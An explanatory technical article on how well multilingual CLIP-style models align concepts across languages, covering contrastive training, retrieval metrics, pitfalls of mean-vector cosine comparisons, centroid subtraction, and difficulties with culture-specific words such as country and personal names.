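# Do Concepts Align Across Languages in Multilingual CLIP Models, and What Does Misalignment Do to Non-English Training Data?

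## How one model connects images with words in many languages

CLIP-style machine-learning models turn images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers), giving similar vectors to a photograph and a sentence that describes it. People use them to search photo collections by typing a description, to sort images into categories, and to pick usable image-text pairs from the web as training data for other models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original model, CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training.

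CLIP's training data leaned heavily towards English. Its developers collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, a list whose core was every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Multilingual versions are meant to give a caption in German, Thai or Swahili much the same vector as its English equivalent. Whether they do, and for which words, affects people who search in those languages. It also affects which non-English image-text pairs engineers select when they use such a model to filter training data for the next one.

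### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns pixels into a vector and a text encoder that turns a string of text into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called embeddings. The model scales each embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The usual measure of how well two embeddings match is their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

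Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the embedding of its text. The batch yields $N^2$ similarities $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$, of which only the $N$ with $i = j$ belong to real pairs. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

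The left-hand term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ texts as options. The right-hand term does the same for each text, with the images as options. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. In CLIP it started at 0.07 and was learned during training with the model's other parameters.

A batch of three pairs might contain photographs of a dog, a teapot and a bridge, each with its caption. The nine similarities between photos and captions form a grid with the right pairs on the diagonal. If the dog photo has a similarity of 0.30 with the dog caption, 0.20 with the teapot caption and 0.10 with the bridge caption, dividing each by a temperature of 0.07 and taking the exponential gives about 73, 17 and 4. The right caption therefore has 77% of the total, and this row adds about 0.26 to the sum. Training lowers that 0.26 by turning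 the vectors for the dog photo and its caption towards each other and away from those of the wrong partners. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs.

This loss depends only on comparisons within the batch, so a matching pair doesn't need a similarity close to 1. It also has no term that compares one text with another. If a batch contains one dog photo with a German caption and a different dog photo with an English caption, nothing directly pulls the two captions together, and the German caption counts as a wrong answer for the photo with the English caption. The captions' embeddings move closer over many batches because both are pulled toward the embeddings of similar images.

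### Classifying and searching

To classify an image, the user writes the candidate labels as text, embeds them, and picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the categories. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

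The wording of the labels affects accuracy. Putting them into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, partly because a word on its own can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds, but the English word *crane* covers both. German has two words, *Kran* and *Kranich*, while French uses *grue* for both. The label texts are in effect the classifier, so translating them creates a different classifier for the same images.

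Retrieval, or search, uses the same comparison. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) formalises it as computing the cosine similarity between a text query and every image, or an image query and every text, and returning the K most similar items. This requires no further training. Because images and texts have separate encoders, the operator of a photo archive can embed the whole collection once and then embed only the queries.

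The standard score is Recall@k, the share of queries whose correct match is among the first k results. *Globetrotter* (2020) follows the usual procedure. It takes 1,000 image-text pairs in a language, uses each image to search all 1,000 texts and each text to search all 1,000 images, and reports Recall@k in each direction for k = 1, 5 and 10. Finding one image among 1,000 is easier than finding it among 3,600, so the score depends on the size of the pool.

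The second figure comes from Crossmodal-3600, or XM3600, a test set often used in research on multilingual models. Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) assembled 3,600 photographs with 261,375 captions in 36 languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Maori and Cusco Quechua. For each language, they looked for 100 photographs with GPS coordinates from an area where people speak it. They mostly succeeded, but Persian needed 14 images from elsewhere on the continent, and the 100 images for Hindi come from anywhere in the world because the photographs from the region had already been used for Bengali and Telugu.

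Annotators wrote the captions in their own languages rather than translating them. They first rated machine-made English captions for 15 images, which familiarized them with the style, and then described the same images without seeing the English captions. For a picture of old racing cars in a museum, a Spanish annotator mentioned the number 42 on one car and a Thai annotator wrote about convertibles, details that do not appear in the English captions.

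Scores on a test set with native captions are never directly comparable across languages, as Manea and Libovický (2025) point out in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*. A caption that includes the number 42, for example, is easier to match to its photo than one that mentions only old cars. Small gaps between languages on XM3600 therefore mean little, though large ones matter more. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* that low-resource languages, those with little text and image-caption data on the web, trail high-resource ones by more than 30 percentage points in Recall@1 on two current models. They also find the gap on test sets with translated captions.

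### A text encoder for many languages

A text encoder trained on English can do barely better than chance in some other languages. *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space* (You, Kang and Jung, 2025) tested the original CLIP in 13 languages on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The right label was among the ten best matches 91% of the time in English, 66% in French, and about 12% in Russian and Korean, compared with 10% for random guessing. French presumably does better because it shares an alphabet and many words with English. The images and their embeddings were the same for every language, so the whole loss comes from the text side.

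Part of the problem starts with the tokeniser, which splits text into subword tokens from a fixed list before the neural network processes it. A common word is one token, while a rare word is split into several. CLIP's list has 49,152 entries. A list compiled mainly from English text splits other languages, especially those in other scripts, into many small fragments. Multilingual encoders have longer lists, but low-resource languages still tend to have fewer entries and need more tokens for the same content.

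After the tokeniser, the same weights process every language. This sharing lets data in one language help with another, and Manea and Libovický cite a hypothesis that having a limited number of parameters forces a model to represent different languages in common ways. But the languages also compete for that limited capacity.

Languages have very unequal shares of the training data. In WebLI-100B, a Google collection of 100 billion image-text pairs, the seven languages that researchers classify as low-resource each make up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the pairs, or about one million to 267 million.

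De Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, tried to separate the effect of splitting words into many tokens from that of having little training data. Using 210 street scenes and 11 nouns such as *car* and *pedestrian*, they measured how much the image regions that match a noun in one language overlap with those that match the English noun. Moving from a small model to a much larger one increased the overlap for Arabic and Chinese, which split into many tokens but have plenty of training data. The overlap fell for Basque and Luxembourgish, which have little data. They infer that a larger model can make up for heavy token splitting but not for a lack of data. This is plausible, but it rests on only four languages, and the overlap also fell somewhat for Italian, which does not lack data.

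Developers can teach a multilingual text encoder to reproduce an existing English encoder's embeddings, as with M-CLIP. Alternatively, they can train a model on image-caption pairs from the whole web, in whatever languages occur there, as with SigLIP 2 and Meta CLIP 2.

### Strong and weak alignment

*Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) describes cross-lingual alignment as the "meaningful similarity" of representations across languages. This means a text should be closer to its translation than to other texts. Whether a model meets this standard can depend on which other texts are compared, and *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes weak from strong alignment on this basis.

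Let $u_i$ be the embedding of a text in one language, $v_i$ the embedding of its translation, and $s$ the cosine similarity. Weak alignment holds for the pair if the translation beats every other text in the target language:

$$s(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i} s(u_i, v_j)$$

Strong alignment requires that the translation also beat every unrelated text in the source language:

$$s(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i} s(u_i, u_j)$$

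The alignment score is the share of pairs that meet a condition. In an example with words from *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022), weak alignment means that French *rapide* is closer to *fast* than to *slow* or *cucumber*. Strong alignment means that it is also closer to *fast* than to the French words *lent* (slow) and *concombre* (cucumber).

*Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) warns that a model can get a perfect score for weak alignment while its languages sit in separate clusters far apart. This separation hurts performance in some settings. Roy and colleagues had text models search for the answer to a question in a pool of sentences in 11 languages. One model had trained on translated question-answer pairs, with each pair in a single language and the languages mixed in the batch. It scored 0.23 on a scale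 from 0 to 1 because it ranked wrong answers in the question's language above right answers in other languages. When the question and answer could be in different languages during training, the score rose to 0.66. But this more strongly aligned model did worse than some of the others at finding answers in the question's own language.

This kind of bias does no direct harm when the model searches a collection of images for a text query, because it ranks only images, but it does when the model searches for an image's caption in a pool of mixed languages.

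Papers define alignment differently. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) calls alignment weak when similarity rises with relatedness of meaning. Manea and Libovický use "alignment" even more loosely, for a model that researchers can fine-tune in one language and then use in another.

### Two texts and an image

All these definitions come from work on text alone. When a model also handles images, "the languages are aligned" can mean that two translations lie close to each other, that both lie close to the right image, or that both rank a collection of images in the same order. People often treat these as the same property, but none of them guarantees the others unless it holds perfectly.

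Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Consistency in Cross-Lingual Cross-Modal Retrieval*, label three angles: $\alpha$ between the image and the text in one language, $\beta$ between the image and the text in another, and $\gamma$ between the two texts. The first two angles constrain $\gamma$ only to lie between $|\alpha - \beta|$ and $\alpha + \beta$, so two captions can be equally close to an image but far from each other. If both captions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the image, an angle of about 73 degrees, they could coincide or be as much as 145 degrees apart. Conversely, two translations can be close to each other and both match the wrong image.

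Even close translations can rank the same images differently. If two texts have a similarity of 0.95, their vectors are about 0.32 apart, so their similarities to any one image can differ by up to that amount. When two candidate photographs are separated by only 0.02, a shift far smaller than 0.32 can swap them.

Recall@k does not measure whether queries in different languages succeed on the same images. If Spanish and Thai queries each find the right image in 50 of 100 cases, both languages score 50%, even when they succeed on entirely different images. Nie and colleagues therefore propose an additional score, Mean Rank Variance, which measures how much an item's rank varies across languages.

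The street-scene experiment shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. In the larger model, the similarity score of the best-matching spot in an image averaged 91% of its English value for the three low-resource languages and 95% for the others, so the match was almost as strong as in English. The ranking of all the spots in the image changed more. Its rank correlation with the English ranking was 0.89 for high-resource languages and 0.69 for low-resource ones. A similarity score can therefore stay close to its English value while the ranking differs considerably. These figures do not carry over to search, because De Curtò and colleagues ranked spots within an image, not images within a collection.

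### Should every language get the same answer?

Manea and Libovický, who reviewed 33 multilingual vision-language models and 23 benchmarks, argue that two goals for these models conflict. Language neutrality means representing a concept the same way in every language, so a word and its translations would ideally share one vector. This suits concepts such as a dog or the Eiffel Tower, which look the same whatever language describes them. Cultural awareness means adapting to what a word brings to mind for the people who use it. For a typical home, a German speaker might picture a gable roof with clay tiles and geraniums in the windows, while someone in sub-Saharan Africa might picture a building made of different materials for a different climate. A family meal might be turkey and pie in the United States and include miso soup in Japan.

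Some of their examples matter less for CLIP-style models. Dogs stand for loyalty in the West, while calling someone a dog can be an insult in Chinese or Arabic, but the insult does not change which photographs show a dog. Homes and meals are harder cases. If the words for *home* in German and Swahili had identical embeddings, both queries would return the same houses in the same order, probably those most common in the training data. The embeddings must differ to return different houses, and that difference would count as an error under any of the alignment scores above. Hämmerl and colleagues have a similar worry about text models, which may be unable to reach complete alignment without also discarding valuable language-specific information.

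Cultural awareness can lead to stereotyping. A model that answers every query in an African language with traditional houses has learned something about culture but misrepresents modern cities. Cultural awareness is also much harder to train for than neutrality. Contrastive training on translated captions enforces neutrality directly, but Manea and Libovický found no training objective for cultural awareness. The only option they found was to include authentic images with descriptions by local speakers. About two-thirds of the benchmarks in their survey rely on translation, and a model scores no higher on these for associating the Swahili word for *home* with Swahili speakers' homes.

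## Measuring alignment with translated word lists and mean vectors

Researchers need to measure how much the embeddings of *home* differ between German and Swahili before they can judge whether the difference is too large or too small. Lists of translated words are the easiest material to use because they require no images. They also let researchers compare kinds of words, such as animals, tools and dishes. One method averages the embeddings in each list into a single mean vector and compares the means across languages. This gives a convenient but easily misread number for each category and pair of languages.

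### From a word list to one number

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a CLIP-style model aligns English and German animal words. They choose $n$ English words and translate them, so that *dog* pairs with *Hund* and *horse* with *Pferd*. They put every word into the same template, such as "A photo of a {word}.", run the texts through the text encoder and scale each embedding to length 1. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of English word $i$ and $v_i$ for that of its German translation. The two mean vectors are

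$$\bar u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

and the cosine between them is

$$C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\bar u \cdot \bar v}{\lVert \bar u \rVert \, \lVert \bar v \rVert}$$

The alternative is to compare each word with its own translation first and average afterwards:

$$C_{\text{word}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \cdot v_i$$

The formulas look alike but compare different pairs of words. Multiplying out $\bar u \cdot \bar v$ gives the average of all $n^2$ products $u_i \cdot v_j$. With ten words there are 100 products, and only ten of them compare a word with its translation. The other 90 compare *dog* with *Pferd*, *horse* with *Hund* and so on. $C_{\text{mean}}$ therefore mostly measures how similar English animal words in general are to German ones.

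$C_{\text{mean}}$ has the advantage of not needing paired words, so speakers of each language could draw up their own lists of, say, breakfast foods, even if few items have an exact counterpart. $C_{\text{word}}$ works only for words that translate one to one.

Keeping the template in English and inserting German words also pushes the embeddings together, because part of the text is then identical in both languages. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured this effect in the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The average cosine between translations of the same concept was 0.45 for bare words and 0.58 when the words were placed in an English sentence about seeing something near a river. Translating the template avoids this problem but adds another translation that could be wrong.

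### An invented example

Suppose each embedding consists of 0.8 of a direction $c$ that all texts share, plus 0.6 of a direction $r_i$ of its own:

$$x_i = 0.8\,c + 0.6\,r_i$$

All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so each embedding has squared length $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Two words with nothing in common have a cosine of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

Now average ten such embeddings. The shared part stays at 0.8, because it is the same in all ten. The ten individual parts point in different directions, and their average shrinks to a squared length of $0.36/10 = 0.036$. The squared length of the mean vector is thus $0.64 + 0.036 = 0.676$. If one list contains English animals and the other contains unrelated German tools, their means have only the shared part in common, so

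$$C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{0.64}{0.676} \approx 0.95$$

No word in either list corresponds to a word in the other, yet the value is 0.95, which could be mistaken for excellent alignment. Removing $c$ from every embedding lowers the value to 0.

Even with $c$ removed, mean vectors cannot show that individual words match. Suppose the model has shuffled the German animals, giving *Hund* the embedding that belongs to *Pferd*, *Pferd* that of *Katze*, and so on, so that every word has the wrong embedding. The German list still contains the same ten vectors, so its mean is unchanged and $C_{\text{mean}}$ is still 1.

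$C_{\text{mean}}$ can also be too low. Suppose that German texts share a direction $c'$, which has a cosine of 0.5 with the English $c$, and that each German word has the same individual direction as its English translation. Every English word then has a cosine of 0.68 with its translation, 0.32 with the other German words and 0.64 with the other English words. Weak and strong alignment both hold for every pair, but $C_{\text{mean}}$ is only 0.53. The table shows both measures for lists of ten words.

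| Lists compared | $C_{\text{word}}$ | $C_{\text{mean}}$ | $C_{\text{word}}$, shared directions removed | $C_{\text{mean}}$, shared directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations with identical embeddings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with every word in the wrong place | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated lists | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Perfect translations, but German shifted as a whole | 0.68 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

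Once the shared directions are removed, $C_{\text{mean}}$ can show whether a category as a whole lies in the same region in both languages. Suppose the individual part of each animal word consists of 0.4 of an "animal" direction and about 0.45 of something specific to the word. A model that puts German animals in the right region but matches none of them to their English counterparts still scores $0.16/0.18 \approx 0.89$. The score reflects that the model represents both lists as animals, but it doesn't show whether a search for *Hund* finds dogs.

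The weight of 0.8 is realistic for some languages. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026), a paper on vector search, uses the same model of embeddings and shows that the average cosine between random texts is the square of the shared weight. In Meta CLIP 2, Han and colleagues found that two different captions in the same language have an average cosine of 0.42 in English, 0.29 in German and 0.62 in Swahili, which correspond to weights of about 0.65, 0.54 and 0.79. Some of that similarity is real, since all the captions describe photographs. But in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026), Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues found that CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 also have a few strong directions that are active only for text and act as a bias. Removing the directions specific to text or to images did not harm the models' performance, so a high cosine can come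 partly from directions that don't help match text with images.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The example suggests three controls. The first is a baseline from unrelated categories. If the English and German animal lists have a $C_{\text{mean}}$ of 0.97, the researcher should also compare the English animal list with German lists of tools, vehicles and furniture. If those comparisons give 0.95, only the difference of 0.02 is specific to animals. Each language needs its own baseline. If single words behaved like Han and colleagues' captions, two unrelated ten-word lists in the same language would have a $C_{\text{mean}}$ of about 0.94 in Swahili and 0.80 in German. Any two Swahili lists would then pass a fixed threshold such as 0.9.

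Another control is to subtract the language centroid, the average embedding $m$ of many varied texts in a language, from every embedding in that language:

$$\tilde u_i = u_i - m_{\text{English}}, \qquad \tilde v_i = v_i - m_{\text{German}}$$

This removes both the direction that all texts share and the shift of a language as a whole. Averaging one caption's vectors across several languages instead keeps the caption's meaning and reduces the differences between languages.

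The centroid should come from many texts other than the category lists, written in the same template. Subtracting the mean of the animal list itself would reduce the animal mean to zero, leaving no direction to compare. Subtracting the average of a few categories is almost as bad, because it artificially pushes them apart. With $k$ unrelated categories of equal weight, any two would then have a cosine of $-1/(k-1)$, which is $-0.5$ for three categories. Ideally, the centroid texts are translations of the same texts in every language, so that the centroids don't pick up differences in topic. *CREST* (2025), a project on safety filters for 100 languages, computed its language averages from translated sentences in this way. Grouping the languages by the cosine between these averages put Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian and Romanian together, which suggests that the averages capture something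 about the language.

Lists also need to be the same length. In the invented example, two unrelated lists have a $C_{\text{mean}}$ of 0.90 with five words each, 0.95 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. A researcher who compares 100 animals with ten festivals could conclude that animals are better aligned even if the only difference is the number of words. Subtracting the centroid does not fully solve this, because the model that gets the animal region right and every individual animal wrong scores 0.89 with ten words and 0.99 with a hundred.

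Even with these controls, two categories can differ in ways that have little to do with meaning. Mathewson found an average cosine of 0.89 between translations of modern international words such as *coffee*, *radio* and *internet*, and 0.80 for a list of basic vocabulary. The international words also had twice the spelling overlap, so the encoder often received nearly the same string in both languages. Among concrete nouns, those that split into more tokens were less well aligned. Anyone who compares categories should therefore match them as far as possible for spelling overlap, token count and word frequency.

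### Checking word by word

Nearest-neighbour translation accuracy, the weak-alignment score applied to single words, is the share of English words whose closest German word is their translation. It detects shuffled lists immediately, and the shared direction has little effect on it. In the invented example, if $t$ is the cosine between the individual parts of two words, the cosine between the whole embeddings is $0.64 + 0.36\,t$, which shrinks the differences between candidates but keeps them in the same order. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* proves this generally, but notes that it holds only approximately for real embeddings, which contain different amounts of the shared direction.

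As with Recall@k, the score depends on the size of the pool. It also depends on the words in the pool, since a hare is harder to tell from a rabbit than from a hammer. All mistakes count equally, whether the top-ranked word is a near-synonym or unrelated. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that, in multilingual sentence embeddings, English *emphasize* and its direct Dutch translation *beklemtonen* have a cosine of only 0.47, while other Dutch verbs score higher.

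The margin is a more gradual measure. It subtracts the average cosine of mismatched pairs from that of matched pairs:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} u_i \cdot v_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot v_j$$

This measure is the average of the diagonal minus the average of everything else in a grid of all the cosines. *uCLIP* (2025) shows such grids for 50 images and their captions in five low-resource languages. A well-aligned model produces a bright diagonal on a dark background.

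*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two generative models, which take images and text as input and write text. The results show why the background matters. French image descriptions in InternVL3.5 and Hindi ones in Qwen3-VL had almost the same average cosine with their English versions, 0.836 and 0.831. But the margin over the background was 0.245 for French and only 0.075 for Hindi. Searching for the matching description succeeded in 99.5% of cases for French and 88.6% for Hindi.

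Raw cosines are therefore a poor way to rank models. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a content-moderation project in Singapore, compared six text-embedding models by the average cosine between English sentences and their translations. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had lower averages for Malay and Tamil than two of the other models, but it performed best on the project's multilingual tasks. The paper suggests that the model loses some alignment by capturing features that are useful for the tasks. The cosines could also be low because the model has a lower background similarity, even if it loses no alignment.

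A simple way to test a word-level measure against chance is to shuffle the translations and recalculate the score. Random words from the same part of speech can also provide a baseline. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* took 20 English words that AI models overuse and looked for the closest match to each among the 200 most overused words in other languages. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.730, compared with 0.668 for ordinary English words. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the 0.730 alone would suggest.

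### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, does not compare words across languages directly. It asks whether the relationships between words are the same in each language. If *dog* is closer to *wolf* than to *teapot*, is *Hund* also closer to *Wolf* than to *Teekanne*? The researcher makes one table of cosines between all the English words and another between all the German words:

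$$R^{\text{en}}_{ij} = \cos(u_i, u_j), \qquad R^{\text{de}}_{ij} = \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Ten words give 45 pairs per table. RSA ranks the pairs in each table from most to least similar and computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

Using ranks makes the result less sensitive to background similarity, because the cosines in a language can all be high and still be in the right order. Zheng and colleagues calculated RSA between English and ten other languages in InternVL3.5. It ranged from 0.63 for Thai to 0.79 for Portuguese.

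Words can lie far from their translations even when RSA is high. Rotating all the German embeddings by the same amount would leave the German table unchanged, but *Hund* could end up far from *dog* and from every photo of a dog. A CLIP-style model would then match German text to images poorly, because the image embeddings would not rotate with the text. Mixed lists can also inflate the score. If a list contains 20 animals and 20 tools, separating the two groups is enough for a fairly high correlation, even if the arrangement within each group is random.

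A related measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, is available for CLIP-style models. It centres each language's vectors, makes a table of their dot products, and takes the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector. With the centred vectors as the rows of matrices $A$ and $B$, this is

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top} A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top} A \rVert_F \, \lVert B^{\top} B \rVert_F}$$

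where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Han and colleagues applied it to the text encoders' last layer, using captions of 1,000 photographs from XM3600. In Meta CLIP 2, pairs of high-resource languages averaged 0.575, and pairs of one high-resource and one low-resource language 0.458. The corresponding figures for SigLIP 2 were 0.388 and 0.302. Differences in content between the native captions account for some of the distance from 1, but probably not for the whole gap between the two groups, since the high-resource captions are native too.

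Older work on text models often looked for a rotation to align two languages. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, did this for ten language models, using 4,397 concepts in seven languages. They learned the rotation from 3,000 concepts and tested it on the remaining 1,397. They chose the nearest neighbour using a variant of cosine similarity that penalises words close to everything, because such words would otherwise be chosen too often. Llama-2 13B matched 59% of French concepts to the right English ones before rotation. For Thai, it matched only about 2% even after rotation, compared with around 30% for Aya-101, a model built for many more languages.

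Testing on separate concepts is essential with this method. In the invented example, any two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.64, so any two ten-word lists have identical tables of cosines. Some rotation or reflection therefore fits one list perfectly onto the other, whatever the words mean, which makes rotations unsuitable for short lists. Rotations also differ from centroid subtraction because they turn a language's embeddings but leave the language's shift in place.

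Peng and Søgaard also found that abstract concepts were better aligned than physical ones, even though the abstract words had more senses on average. After rotation, Llama-2 13B matched 63% of abstract French concepts and 50% of physical ones. They attribute this to frequency, since the median abstract word occurs about two and a half times as often in English Wikipedia as the median physical word. They did not test this explanation by matching the words for frequency, but it is a good reason to match them when comparing categories.

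### What centring shows in related models

The most detailed results on centroid subtraction come from models that are not CLIP-style. Mathewson studied the NLLB-200 translation encoder with 101 basic concepts, such as *water*, *night* and *dog*, in 135 languages. The main measure was the average distance between different concepts divided by the average distance between translations of the same concept. This ratio would be about 1 if translations were no closer than unrelated words, and shuffling the concepts within each language gave 1.01, as expected.

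For bare words the ratio was 1.15, which suggests very little alignment. Subtracting each language's centroid raised it to 2.46. The improvement was as large for pairs of languages in different scripts, so shared spelling cannot explain it. Subtracting one overall mean for all languages raised the ratio only to 1.76, so most of the improvement came from removing each language's own shift. With the English sentence around the words, the ratio was 2.25 before subtraction and 2.69 after. The sentence had already removed most of the differences between languages, so the choice of template alone can make the same encoder look poorly or well aligned.

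Mathewson also found that the concept accounted for 45% of the variation among the bare-word embeddings and the language for 26%. The remaining 30% or so depended on the particular word in the particular language, and subtracting a centroid cannot remove it. An average over the whole list also hides large differences between words. On a scale corrected for shared directions, the average cosine between translations was 0.91 for *night* and 0.12 for *louse*.

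Zheng and colleagues studied the internal vectors of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, using 4,146 image descriptions in English and ten other languages. They estimated each language's centroid from about half of the descriptions and measured its effect on the other half. Between the ten languages, the average margin rose from 0.18 to 0.66 in InternVL3.5 and from 0.09 to 0.69 in Qwen3-VL. The average cosine of mismatched descriptions fell to almost exactly 0 in both models, from 0.65 in InternVL3.5 and 0.81 in Qwen3-VL.

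These changes are less dramatic than they look. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) points out that the average cosine between random points is always 0 once their mean is 0, whatever the shape of the data. The fall to 0 therefore follows from the arithmetic. The margin also rises automatically. In the invented example, removing the shared direction raises it from 0.36 to 1, although every word keeps the same nearest neighbour.

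The search results are better evidence. In Qwen3-VL, removing the shift between languages raised the share of descriptions correctly matched between English and Thai from 88.1% to 99.9%, and Hindi improved by a similar amount. The shift had therefore caused matching errors, even though the descriptions already corresponded across languages. French started at 99.7%, so it had little room to improve. Single words would be harder to match than whole descriptions, which contain many clues.

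In models that generate text, the centroid helps determine which language they write in. When Zheng and colleagues pushed the internal vectors of InternVL3.5 towards the English centroid by about 0.3% of their length, the model answered all its Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese prompts in English. CLIP-style models don't generate text, and Han and colleagues found that erasing language identity from their embeddings barely changes retrieval. Subtracting the centroid is therefore useful for measuring alignment in CLIP-style models, but is unlikely to repair them.

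The size of the effect may not carry over either. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) finds that CLIP's embeddings share a common direction much less than those of text-generating language models, and attributes this partly to contrastive training. The background cosines in Meta CLIP 2 are also lower than those in the two generative models. Whether any correction is needed depends on the encoder. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and found that plain cosine works best when an encoder spreads its variation evenly over many directions. When a few directions dominate, rank-based measures do better, by around 20% on average.

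### When the translation is wrong

All these methods assume that the lists contain correct translations. A translation program given only the word *bark* has to guess whether it means part of a tree or the sound a dog makes. If the program picks the wrong sense, the model gets a low score for correctly keeping two different meanings apart.

The mean-vector method makes such mistakes hard to notice. In the invented example, one wrong translation out of ten lowers $C_{\text{mean}}$ from 1 to 0.995, and five wrong translations lower it only to 0.97. Centring removes the shared direction and gives scores of 0.9 and 0.5, which makes the errors visible. Word-level scores also show which words to check.

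A dictionary organised by meaning avoids the guess. WordNet is an English dictionary of this kind that groups synonyms under a numbered concept, and similar dictionaries in other languages use the same numbers. Peng and Søgaard built their lists from concepts whose number appears in all seven languages, so they needed no translation program. *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) uses a larger multilingual dictionary for the same purpose, so ImageNet's *walking stick* is translated as the insect in every language. The drawback is that these dictionaries don't cover every concept in every language, and they are least likely to be complete for low-resource languages. Peng and Søgaard stopped at seven languages because adding more would have left too few shared concepts.

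Words linked by meaning can still be ambiguous. The list may correctly pair *bark* with German *Rinde*, which never means the sound of a dog, but the encoder still receives the ambiguous English string. Its embedding of *bark* may mix both senses, so it may lie some distance from the embedding of *Rinde*. In Mathewson's data, *bark*, *lie* and *fly* were among the concepts with low alignment. A more specific template, such as "A photo of the {word} of a tree.", would help, but the researcher would have to write one for each ambiguous word.

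Even unambiguous translations may not mean quite the same thing. Slator's *New Research*, a trade press article, describes a study that tested this for 1,010 concepts in 41 languages. For English *beautiful*, an algorithm collected words that often appear nearby, such as *colorful*, *love* and *sparkle*, translated them into French, and measured how close they were to *beau*. It then repeated the process from French to English. If a word and its translation tend to appear near words with different meanings, some of the distance between their embeddings may reflect a real difference in meaning.

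## Why country names, dishes and other culture-specific terms are hard to align

Dictionaries pair English *beautiful* with French *beau*, even though the two may not mean quite the same thing, but English has no equivalent for Turkish *yalı*, a waterside mansion of the kind that lines the Bosphorus. Country names such as *Germany* and *Deutschland* translate exactly, but they have no typical picture. A list of "cultural" words that includes countries, people, dishes and buildings therefore mixes terms that can misalign for different reasons.

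### Countries, people and things

Country names have exact translations, but the translations can look nothing alike. Germany is *Allemagne* in French, *Niemcy* in Polish and *Saksa* in Finnish, whereas Portugal has almost the same spelling in all four languages. An image paired with a country name can show a flag, a map, a famous building, a football team or an ordinary street.

Nationality words are hard to translate exactly. The English word *German* can refer to a person or a language, or be an adjective. Spanish uses *alemán* for a German man and *alemana* for a German woman, so a translator of "A photo of a German." has to choose one. The images that accompany the word mostly show people, but some show food, cars or other things a caption might describe as German. Some English country names also have unrelated meanings. The original CLIP converts all text to lower case, so the country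 Turkey and the bird become the same string, while German has separate words for them, *Türkei* and *Truthahn*.

Personal names usually have no translation. Priya is still Priya in German, and Japanese writers spell the name by sound as プリヤ. *John*, *Juan* and *Johann* have the same origin, but replacing one with another is a mistake except for a few people, such as popes and kings. Spelling a name in another alphabet can also lose information. For example, *Wei* can stand for several Chinese characters. A face in an image doesn't show what the person is called, so a model may mainly learn what famous people with that name look like.

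Even choosing typical names is difficult. *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined stories that vision-language models wrote about people in different countries. India has more than 700 linguistic communities, but 89% of the Indian names in the stories came from Hindi or Sanskrit. Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, but 92% of the Nigerian names were Yoruba or Igbo. A researcher who asks an AI model for a list of Indian names will probably get names from only part of India.

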